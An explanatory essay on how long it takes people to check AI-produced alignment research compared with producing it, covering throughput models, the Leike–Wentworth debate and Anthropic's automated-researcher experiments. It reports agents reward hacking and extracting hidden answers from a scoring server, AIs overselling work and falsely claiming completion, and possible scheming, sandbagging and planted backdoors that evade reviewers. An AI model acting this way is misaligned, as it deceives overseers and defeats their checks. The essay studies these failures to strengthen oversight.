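# The time it takes to check AI-produced alignment research, compared with the time it takes to produce it

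## What checking alignment research involves and how it can limit the pace

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on finding out whether they do. Much of it is experimental. For example, a team might train a language model in a new way and then test whether it deceives users less often. Other work consists of mathematical proofs, or of claims about the computations inside a model.

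Until recently, people did almost all of this work. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own) that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine of them did 800 hours of research in five days, at about $22 an hour. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in their technical account of the experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that thousands of such agents working in parallel could in principle do months of human research in hours.

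These agents were built to make up for a shortage of people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes the usual process as a slow loop in which a human researcher proposes a method, runs the experiment, and checks that the fix also works in unfamiliar situations without damaging the model's general abilities. Agents can now propose methods and run experiments quickly, but people still have to spend time deciding whether to believe the results. Anthropic expects that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

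This matters most to a developer with little time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes one plan in which the leading company uses its lead (the time before competitors reach its present level) of two to nine months for alignment work and then hands over to AI systems. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, reports that some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper itself argues that weak institutions will hold the work back more than any lack of intelligence in the AI systems. A backlog of unread results would be a nuisance to a developer with ten years, but a developer with four months may have to do without those results or rely on them unread.

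### What a reviewer does

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method halves the rate at which a model lies. A reviewer first establishes which lies the claim covers, in which model, and what the comparison is. The reviewer then reads the method and the code, and might find that test questions leaked into the training data. Next, the reviewer reruns the experiment or tries the method on a different model. Finally, the reviewer judges what the result implies, since a model that lies less on a test may not lie less in use.

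Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, breaks the job down further and attributes most of the labour to checking validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support the claim. A reviewer can often form a first view of a paper's novelty or importance from the abstract and a figure. To check validity, the reviewer has to reconstruct the argument from its evidence, methods and unstated assumptions, and every new reader has to do this again.

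How much of the checking a computer can do depends on the task. An outcome-gradable task is one whose success a program can score, for example on a hidden test set. Somebody still has to look for reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean, though a person may still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Computers can do the least checking on fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which competent experts may disagree. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment has unusually many fuzzy tasks. Nobody can safely give a suspect system the chance to do serious harm, so researchers study stand-ins such as honesty tests and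 then judge what the results imply. The broadest judgement of this kind is an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely an AI system is to be dangerously misaligned. Developers can also use AI reviewers, which are AI systems that check the work of other AI systems or of people.

Checking time is measured below in reviewer-hours, the hours a qualified person spends checking a result. A report's length is a poor guide to how many it will need. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out in *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) that a short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be quick to check. Checking time also depends on expertise, since a claim that an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days.

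### The throughput model

Throughput is the number of results that pass through a stage of work in a given time. A simple model of research with compulsory review has two stages, production and review, and the slower one sets the pace:

accepted results per week = acceptance rate × the smaller of (results produced per week, results reviewers can check per week)

The acceptance rate is the share of reviewed results that are sound enough to use. Reviewing capacity is the number of reviewer-hours available each week divided by the hours that one review takes. Any results the agents produce beyond that capacity are added to a backlog.

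Suppose agents produce 100 results a week, and a quarter of them are sound. Ten reviewers each have 30 hours a week, or 300 hours in total, and a review takes 4 hours, so they can check 75 results. If we assume for now that the reviewers make no mistakes, they accept about 19 of those, and the backlog grows by 25 results a week.

| Change to the invented example | Produced | Reviewed | Accepted | Added to backlog |
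|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75 | about 19 | 25 |
| AI output doubles | 200 | 75 | about 19 | 125 |
| Share of sound results doubles | 100 | 75 | about 38 | 25 |
| Review time halves | 100 | 100 | 25 | 0 |

Doubling AI output only makes the backlog of unreviewed results grow faster. Doubling the share of results that are sound doubles the number accepted, because reviewers find twice as many sound results in the same hours. Halving the review time raises capacity to 150 results, but less than doubles the number accepted because only 100 are available to review. If AI output doubled as well, reviewers would check 150 and accept about 38.

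Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe a real backlog of this kind from outside alignment. They set coding agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month, and within weeks had material for 45 papers and 8 proposed programmes of experiments. If each item took three working days to check, one person would need about 160 working days to check them all, and they think three days is, if anything, too low. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so they had no obvious reason to discard the rest.

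The model requires humans to review everything, but in practice some results get only a machine check or no check at all. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI-assisted work, gives a formula for the share of output that gets checked. If machines can do 20% of the checking and humans have the capacity to do half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If output doubles and the staff stays the same, the share falls to 40%. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention an AI research system, ScientistTwo, that generated 86 papers, of which human reviewers read 33.

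The other quantities may also change as output grows. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal whose editor cannot observe the quality of submissions and relies partly on how ambitious they look. When papers become easier to produce, weak researchers can imitate ambitious work, so more of the reviewers' attention goes to weaker papers. Reviewers then see less point in reviewing and offer fewer hours. Past a certain level of technology, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even with the best possible editorial policy. A developer pays its reviewers, so they are less likely to cut back than a journal's volunteers. But the developer would find it harder to avoid losing visible signs of quality, because an agent's write-up of a bad experiment can be as polished as its write-up of a good one.

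Achim also distinguishes the depth of a review from the time it takes, which matters for the last row of the table. Better tools might halve the review time at the same depth. Skimming would also halve it, but reviewers would miss more.

### The checking ratio and Amdahl's law

The checking ratio, *c*, is the hours a reviewer needs to check a result divided by the hours a human expert would have needed to produce it. If an expert would take 40 hours to produce a result and a reviewer needs 4 hours to check it, *c* is 0.1.

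The ratio limits how much a researcher can gain by switching from producing results to reviewing them. Suppose one result takes *p* hours to produce by hand, so the researcher produces *T*/*p* results in *T* hours. Now suppose that AI labour is free and unlimited but a human must review every AI result, which takes *cp* hours, where *c* is the ratio. Reviewing full time, the researcher gets through *T*/(*cp*) results, which is 1/*c* times as many. A ratio of 0.1 allows at most a tenfold gain and a ratio of 0.5 at most a doubling. If the ratio is above 1, the researcher would get more done by hand.

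The real gain is usually smaller, because reviewers also spend hours on results that fail. In the invented example, each review takes 4 hours and one result in four is accepted, so each accepted result takes 16 reviewer-hours. If an expert would have needed 40 hours to produce the same sound result, the gain is 2.5, even though *c* is 0.1 and the ceiling is 10. In general, the gain is the acceptance rate divided by *c*, assuming the expert's own work would have been sound.

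People dispute whether research is easier to check than to produce, but *c* is certainly below 1 in some cases. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) reports an AI-assisted answer to a question about AdaBoost, a standard machine-learning algorithm, that had been open for nearly 15 years. Checking the argument took far less work than producing it from scratch would have, but the work was still substantial and required its own kind of expertise.

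The ceiling resembles Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. If extra processors make a share *f* of a job run *N* times as fast, the whole job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*) times as fast. The speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − *f*), however many processors are added, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. For a team that already reviews all its human-made results, each result takes one unit of time to produce and *c* units to review. If production time falls to zero, the team works (1 + *c*)/*c*, or 1 + 1/*c*, times as fast. That is one more than the individual researcher's 1/*c*, because the team was already spending time on review.

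*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's reasoning to human effort in AI-assisted work generally. Besides checking, it counts the time people spend specifying what they want, correcting errors and dividing the work into pieces. In Liang's model, the time for each of these grows in proportion to the size of the task, so better agents reduce the human hours per unit of work, but twice the work still takes twice the hours. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows from the model's assumptions, and that tests or formal proofs that a machine can check would violate one of them. Specification may take considerable time in alignment research. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without overfitting, which people must do before there is any result to review.

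Amdahl's law also implies a growing incentive to remove human steps. As automation spreads, the remaining human steps take up more of the total time, so removing one yields a larger speed-up than the last removal did. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, expect competition to push developers towards handing review to AI systems for this reason. They cite Anthropic's report that sessions with its model Claude are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input.

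### Turnaround time

Turnaround time, the time between the completion of a result and the verdict on it, can be long even when the review takes few reviewer-hours. In the invented example, the backlog is 200 results after eight weeks. If reviewers take them in order, a new result waits more than two and a half weeks for a four-hour review. Machines also add delays. In the AdaBoost case, GPT-5.4 Pro took about twelve and a half hours in total to answer the verification prompts, and a person could do something else during that time.

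The difference is clear in the monitoring of AI agents, where developers have published some timings. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from an agent's action to an automatic alarm, from the alarm to human review, and from review to remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, the alarm came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of alarms would lengthen the wait for review. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged transcripts a week. At that rate, 5,000 flags from a single incident would take 100 weeks to review, though the company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

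When research has to be done within a short lead, the time each check takes limits how many steps can follow one another. If each experiment depends on the verdict on the last, and a verdict takes three weeks, a four-month lead has room for about five successive steps, however many experiments run in parallel. Researchers can avoid this limit by building on results before anyone has checked them. Celik and Al-Hashimi call the outstanding checks "verification debt". An unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional. The debt begins when a later claim or decision depends on the idea, because any correction then has to be carried through everything built on it.

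### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Real reviewers accept some unsound results and reject some sound ones. Suppose the reviewers in the invented example misjudge one in ten sound results and one in ten unsound ones. Of the 75 results they review, about 19 are sound and 56 are not. They reject about 2 of the sound results and accept the other 17, along with nearly 6 unsound ones, so about a quarter of the results they accept are unsound. If half of the AI's results were sound, only one in ten of the results these reviewers accepted would be unsound.

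The number of mistakes depends on volume as well as accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by 50%. The paper adds that human inspectors miss a disproportionate number of rare faults, so highly accurate AI output can take more effort to check.

Reviewers who reject a sound result waste it, and when the lead is short, it might have been the one method that would have worked. Accepting a flawed result is usually more dangerous in alignment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in most sciences, later experiments expose errors that reviewers missed. In alignment, however, an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. Stricter review lowers that risk, but it takes more reviewer-hours per result and leads reviewers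 to reject more sound work.

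## The dispute over whether research is easier to check than to produce

In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposed building an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. The plan relied on the research taking less time to check than to produce. Leike, Schulman and Wu believed that evaluating it was substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI help, so human researchers would gradually move from producing to reviewing. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the four-year deadline OpenAI gave the plan the following year. In that time, a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever hoped to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

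### Leike's argument

Leike gave his reasons in December 2022, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argues that people do not have to solve alignment once and for all, because a system that helps them make faster progress would be enough. If AI systems generate most of the research, people can concentrate on evaluating it, and they benefit even if the AI is a somewhat worse researcher than they are. He adds that they should discard anything they cannot evaluate rigorously.

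Leike thinks evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems that it cannot quickly solve. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones that they could never build. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. Leike notes that nutritional supplements are an exception, since checking what a pill contains takes expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality products are common.

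Leike's one example that gives hours comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, for four reviews of three hours each. That is a checking ratio of about 0.012, so a researcher who switched from writing to reviewing could be up to 80 times as productive. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, which Leike considers very high for so little effort. However, two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the share NeurIPS accepts, would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, because both committees could miss the same error, and three hours leaves a reviewer little time to rerun an experiment.

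Leike does not think these examples settle the matter for alignment. He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who found a solution could not convince others that it worked. A commenter on Leike's earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), worried instead that a bad proposal might win support, because people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. The commenter cited the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence.

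In the same discussion, Leike separates a strong version of his claim from a weak one. The strong version, which he thinks is probably false, is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He is fairly optimistic about the weak version, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a model that points out a possible bug in a program. Checking whether the bug is real is much easier than finding it would have been. He is less worried about reviewers rejecting good proposals, since a developer can use more computing power to generate others.

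Leike's 2022 essay also contains some of the best examples against his view. Signing your name is easier than establishing whether a given signature is yours. An AI system that wanted to deceive its reviewers could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this method would miss it. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code until they have checked it, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw, which would make the checking ratio about 1.

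### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who reason from P and NP that checking is easier than solving have picked favourable examples. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the claim holds among problems that are easy to check, which he considers much less impressive. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. A programmer can write one in a minute, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

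Several commenters on the post replied that a client does not have to accept every program. If the client cannot tell whether a program halts, they can ask for a simpler one or for a proof. That works as long as the client knows when they are unsure. A programmer who wants to fool the client will look for a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't.

Turning to ordinary review, one commenter pointed out that papers are easier to review than to write, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Another answered that this is only because nobody expects them to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error carried a death sentence. The first commenter replied that hardly anyone would feel competent to write one on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful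 chance of catching mistakes. Whether that chance is enough depends on what the result is for. A team that adopts a useless training trick loses some time, but Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about errors in a safety assessment that nobody finds before deployment.

Wentworth's other argument is that a buyer who does not understand a subject has little hope of telling a good expert from a bad one. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he recalls a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client does not know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth imagines something similar with a language model. Someone asks the model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan, and it produces the sort of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague inspects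 the model's internals and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone. Their boss trusts the answer, although the model never assessed the plan. None of them knows that anything has gone wrong, so they cannot fix the problem by trial and error.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) applies the same reasoning to shopping. Wentworth understands Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to believe that solutions are generally easy to verify, and he disagrees. He writes that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find a flaw that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice the flaw when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it.

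One commenter answered that a buyer has limited time and only needs the purchase to be an improvement. This seems right about refrigerators. Wentworth may have a worse one than he could have had, but he would not do better by building his own. Some alignment research is similar, since a training method doesn't have to be the best possible one to be useful. But a monitoring system with a blind spot could be worse than no system if a developer trusts it and deploys a model they would otherwise have held back.

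Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn the subject, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, thinks the reviewers are already qualified. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment researchers will be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher because it is in their own field. But Wentworth means expertise in aligning systems much smarter than people, and nobody has had such a system to study. Both may therefore be right, Leike about experiments on present models and Wentworth about whether the findings will hold for later ones. Wentworth also gives a significant probability to people handing over most alignment work to AI and getting good results, though he does not expect it.

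### Judging the work or judging the worker

A reviewer can also look at how a result was produced. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it. For a string theory textbook, the first means working through the physics, and the second means considering the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it received.

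Most judgements combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob does not seem capable of inventing such a good story. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would prove very little. Similarly, a code review may catch every honest mistake but miss a bug the programmer hid on purpose. The review can still be adequate if there are separate reasons to trust the programmer.

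This is a reason to be careful with the NeurIPS figures. Reviewers can spend so little time on a paper partly because they assume that the authors ran the experiments and tried to get them right. If they cannot assume that of an AI agent, they have to check more of its output to reach the same confidence, and the checking ratio rises. Developers can instead try to gather evidence about the agent, by studying how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones or by inspecting its reasoning and internal computations.

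Carlsmith also ranks research by how well people can evaluate it. Work aimed at improving a number, such as the rate at which a model flatters its users, is the easiest to evaluate. Next comes what he calls normal science, which includes physics, biology and mathematics. Scientists can test a disputed interpretation with another experiment, and mathematicians have a good record of deciding whether a proof is correct, even without a computer. He puts most empirical alignment research in this group. For example, models fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned in other ways, and anyone who doubts an explanation for this can train more models. Such experiments run at the speed of computers, which gives alignment researchers an advantage over biologists.

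Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because reviewers cannot settle disagreements with experiments or formal methods, and can only think and argue. In alignment, it includes describing how an AI system might become dangerous, defining agency, and making the overall case that a system is safe. Research belongs in this category because of how it can be evaluated, regardless of how hard the thinking was. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Philosophers and people who forecast the distant future have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

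Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical research first and use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether people find more of them with AI help. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. Researchers would still have to judge how far success on these experiments, which have known answers, carries over to new arguments about the safety of a future system, which don't.

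Most of this analysis assumes that the AI systems are not scheming, that is, deliberately working against their developers to gain power. A scheming system might sabotage its research or hold back its best work, so reviewers would need to meet a higher standard.

### Clymer's proposal

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, accepts that people will be unable to grade much of the research they want from AI. Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) proposes training agents on questions that people can grade, and relying on the training to carry over to questions they cannot. Graders would score how an agent reasons, including how it responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They would avoid questions on which they have strong opinions, such as whether guns should be legal, so that agents do not learn to agree with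 them. Clymer suggests asking how student loan policies affect university enrolment instead. The developer would train several agents in slightly different ways and have them research and debate a question such as whether to deploy a model. Clymer thinks the developer should defer to the agents if this process gives better conclusions than people would reach on their own.

To test whether the training carries over, a developer could leave everything after 2020 out of the training data. It could then see whether the agents forecast later events better than people do, or rediscover the main results of those years. If the approach worked, people would spend their checking time validating the agents instead of reviewing every result.

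Clymer acknowledges that graders reward reasoning that looks good to them, so an agent might learn to please its audience. It could know more than any economist about the minimum wage and still tell politicians what they want to hear. Graders' politics will also influence how they grade answers to apparently neutral questions. The main weakness is that the proposal does not work on badly misaligned agents. An agent that only wants human approval may appear to seek the truth throughout its training and stop when doing so would no longer win approval. Developers would need other evidence to rule this out, and the agents would have to remain aligned as their work became more complex. Clymer asks only that agents be about as earnest as the people they replace.

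The test on past research shows ability better than honesty. One commenter pointed out that an agent could behave well only when it can tell that people know how to evaluate its work, and that withholding enough information to prevent this might severely limit its ability to do research. Another commenter found language models hard to use for mathematics and unusual algorithms because their mistakes look so plausible. Finding and fixing the mistakes seemed to take longer than doing the work unaided, which would mean a checking ratio above 1.

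Some evidence suggests that good behaviour on easily checked tasks carries over only partly to tasks that are harder to check. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), AI systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they have not. They do this mostly on larger or more difficult tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. *Benchmarking real work* adds anecdotal evidence that models do worse on tasks graded by hand. Difficulty may explain some of this, since tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do.

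Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks but made little progress, and he is not sure why. In 2022 he had warned against relying on training to carry over to work that people no longer evaluate, because they cannot tell whether it does. He has nevertheless become more optimistic, partly because researchers can now measure progress in several areas of alignment. Where they cannot, he suggests letting agents try many ideas, filtering the findings, and having the agents replicate the most interesting ones many times. This would save reviewers' time by using more computing power, but agents could replicate a misguided experiment without revealing its flaw.

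### Skill, time and reliability

People who say that checking is easier may mean that it needs less skill, that it takes less time, or that it is reliable. A task can be easy in one of these ways but not another. The throughput model already accounts for time and reliability. Skill also matters to the model, because the skill required determines how many people can review.

Checking can need little skill and still take a long time. Suppose an agent claims that its new training method stopped a model from recommending particular medicines in 5,000 long conversations. Any careful reader can check this, but reading the conversations at three minutes each takes 250 hours. If an expert could have developed and tested the method in 100 hours, the checking ratio is 2.5.

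A NeurIPS reviewer spends three hours on a paper that took 1,000 hours to write, but may need almost as much training as its author. The ratio of checking time to writing time leaves out that training. In the 2022 discussion of Leike's post, a commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher. Alignment researchers may still have a lot to learn about how to recognise good alignment research.

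A quick check that needs no skill can still be unreliable. A program can score an agent's method without human help, but Anthropic excluded 2.4% of its agents' work for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Leike considered rewriting suspect code from scratch, which may be more reliable but saves no time.

Much of the evidence in the dispute concerns only one of these claims. Leike's example of football spectators shows that people can judge a performance they couldn't match, and his NeurIPS figures show that review can be short. Wentworth's objections are mainly about reliability rather than speed, and a buyer who misses a flaw in a refrigerator may well have chosen it quickly.

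### Where the comparison with puzzles holds

Sudoku and crosswords are the usual examples of work that is easier to check than to do, and the AI researcher Jason Wei uses both in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Checking a completed sudoku is quick, reliable and easy enough for a child, because the rules cover everything a solution has to satisfy. All the evidence is in the grid, so the checker doesn't need to know who filled it in or why.

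Some research results are also easier to check than to produce. If an agent reports that a certain prompt makes a model explain how to build a weapon, a reviewer can enter the prompt and see whether the model complies. Someone who claims that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in. A commenter under Wentworth's post looked at entries to a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

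To confirm a claim that something exists, a reviewer only has to check one example. Confirming that no example exists is much harder. A reviewer who tries 1,000 prompts without getting weapon instructions has not shown that no prompt would produce them. Even sudoku has this problem, because checking that a puzzle has no other solution requires a search. Many of the results that developers most want are claims that no example exists, such as that a model has no hidden goal or that a monitor will catch every serious attempt at sabotage. An AI reviewer can help by pointing out flaws, but as one commenter observed, people could fix every flaw it named and still not know whether any remained.

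The comparison also fails when nobody can write down all the rules. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly check whether it works. A user can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site is secure. Similarly, a model that passes an honesty test may still lie once it is in use.

Researchers can sometimes make a result more like a puzzle by asking for better evidence. Suppose an agent writes code that works only if a certain number is prime. The agent has a reliable hunch that the number is prime but cannot show why. Leike would throw out the code, even if the hunch was right. Reviewers would spend less time on each result under this policy, but they would lose sound work whenever the agent could not justify it. Leike thought alignment research could tolerate a fairly large loss of this kind, because an automated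 researcher does not have to compete with other products in a market.

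## Anthropic's two experiments with automated alignment researchers

Checking should take people the least time when a program can score the results. Anthropic ran two experiments of this kind in 2026, the first of which Leike co-authored. In both, agents running its model Claude proposed ways to train other models, tested them and received a score for each attempt. The agents could start on the next idea without waiting for a person to review the last one, but people had to build the tests beforehand and interpret the scores afterwards.

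### The April experiment: weak-to-strong supervision

Developers usually train models with the help of people who can tell good answers from bad ones. People may be unable to do this once AI systems are much smarter than them. To study this problem now, researchers use a weak model in place of the people and a stronger model in place of the smarter system. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model on those labels. This method, called weak-to-strong supervision, succeeds if the strong model ends up much better than the weak one.

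Wen and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with about 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels picks it 80% of the time. If a student trained on the teacher's labels reaches 65%, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

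Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The nine agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in a total of 800 hours of work over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though Anthropic reports that they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two authors did.

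The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, while Wen and colleagues tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to the server that held the correct answers, so their score of 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test data into validation data, which researchers use to choose between methods, not to judge the winner.

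Trying the methods on new data is a fairer test. Anthropic applied two of the agents' methods, with some tuning, to tasks where models had to recognise correct answers in maths and coding. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much worse for code.

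Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Scores rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, the method tested had reached 0.78 in the original search. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore still be untested at this scale. Wen and colleagues suspect their own implementation was at fault, because they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences. Either way, people still have a research problem to solve before a production model can benefit from the agents' five days of work.

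### Where people spent their time

Wen and colleagues worked hard to make the tests difficult to cheat on. They checked that a model could not do well just by remembering its original training data. In the coding test, they made correct and incorrect programs equally common at each level of difficulty, so that an agent could not use difficulty to guess the answer. They also collected programs from several models, so that any one model's style would be less of a clue.

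The agents cheated anyway. Some found patterns in the maths and coding data that predicted the right answers without help from the teacher. Others kept retrying until they got a higher score by chance, or used the scoring server to work out answers that were meant to be secret. None of the authors had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the tests, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The authors therefore had the agents optimise their methods on the chat task, which was harder to exploit, and used maths and coding only to test whether the methods transferred.

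Testing on data from a different source, a common automatic safeguard, did not catch methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data, because those methods also did well on the second source. Someone had to look at how the methods worked to catch them. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating, and that any use of automated researchers will require people to inspect both the results and the methods.

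The authors also had to understand the methods that didn't cheat. One of these, which they call alien, trains the student on only half of the examples, keeping those whose labels fit the student's internal representation of the data, for instance because the teacher gave similar examples the same label. The idea is unusual, but a specialist can follow it from a short outline. The agents also made review easier by running experiments to find which parts of a method mattered and removing most of those that didn't.

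Wen and colleagues write that they spend "far less time understanding and verifying" the AI researchers' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. They did not publish hours for this work, or for building the tests and looking for hacks. Their statement suggests a checking ratio well below 1, but it does not support a particular figure, and it leaves out the time they spent on the tests.

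Wen and colleagues were unusually well prepared to review these methods because they had chosen the problem, built the test and spent a week tuning earlier methods. A reviewer from another team would first have to learn much of this background. Wen and colleagues also expect checking to become harder if developers reward agents only for their scores, because the agents may then find methods that work but nobody understands. They suggest also training agents to make their work understandable.

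### From reviewing results to designing tests

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move to designing evaluations, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a team needs 120 hours to build a test and repair it after the first hacks, and 2 hours to understand each method it might use. If the agents try 200 methods and the team reads the best five, people spend 130 hours in total. If the agents try 2,000 methods, the team can still read only the best five, and the total stays the same.

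The saving depends on how good the test is. If the test rewards a shortcut, the five best methods may all use it, and the team has to repair the test and run the search again. More attempts give the agents more chances to find a shortcut. Even when all goes well, the team needs a new test for each new problem. With 300 reviewer-hours a week, it could take on about two problems a week, however little the agents cost to run.

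It is uncertain how much alignment research people can turn into problems of this kind. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists several areas that already have a usable measure. PGR works for weak-to-strong supervision and some related problems. For production models, Anthropic uses automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the conversation. For other areas, Leike suggests writing a scoring guide, letting agents optimise for it, and rewriting it until it is hard to exploit. People would have to inspect the agents' work after each round to see whether the guide needed more revision.

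*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running alignment experiments from conceptual research, which includes working out how to measure alignment. The agents in the April experiment did the first kind of work, after human researchers had decided what to measure. If automation leaves people mainly conceptual work, they will spend more of their time on the research that Carlsmith considers hardest to evaluate. A flawed test may also do more damage than a flawed result, because it can mislead the team about every method the agents submit.

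Agents might eventually design the tests too, but they still benefit from human help. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent write tests of AI research ability. The agent wrote ten tasks and revised its work over ten rounds, using other models' scores and criticism from an AI reviewer. Without human direction, it produced tasks that were much too easy. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the process, scored 98 out of 100 on them.

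Li and colleagues then had people tell the agent what to test. When the agent received a one-sentence instruction, Claude Opus 5 scored 83 on one set of tasks and 91 on another. When it received a detailed specification and selected source material, Claude Opus 5 scored 66 and 84. Detailed direction therefore helped the agent make harder tests, though much more in one case than in the other. The evidence is limited, because the experiment included only one run without human direction, and a harder test isn't necessarily a more valid one. The AI reviewer caught some serious faults, such as background files that revealed the answers.

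### The August experiment: ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a larger experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and a separate program then scored the resulting model on three to five public benchmarks.

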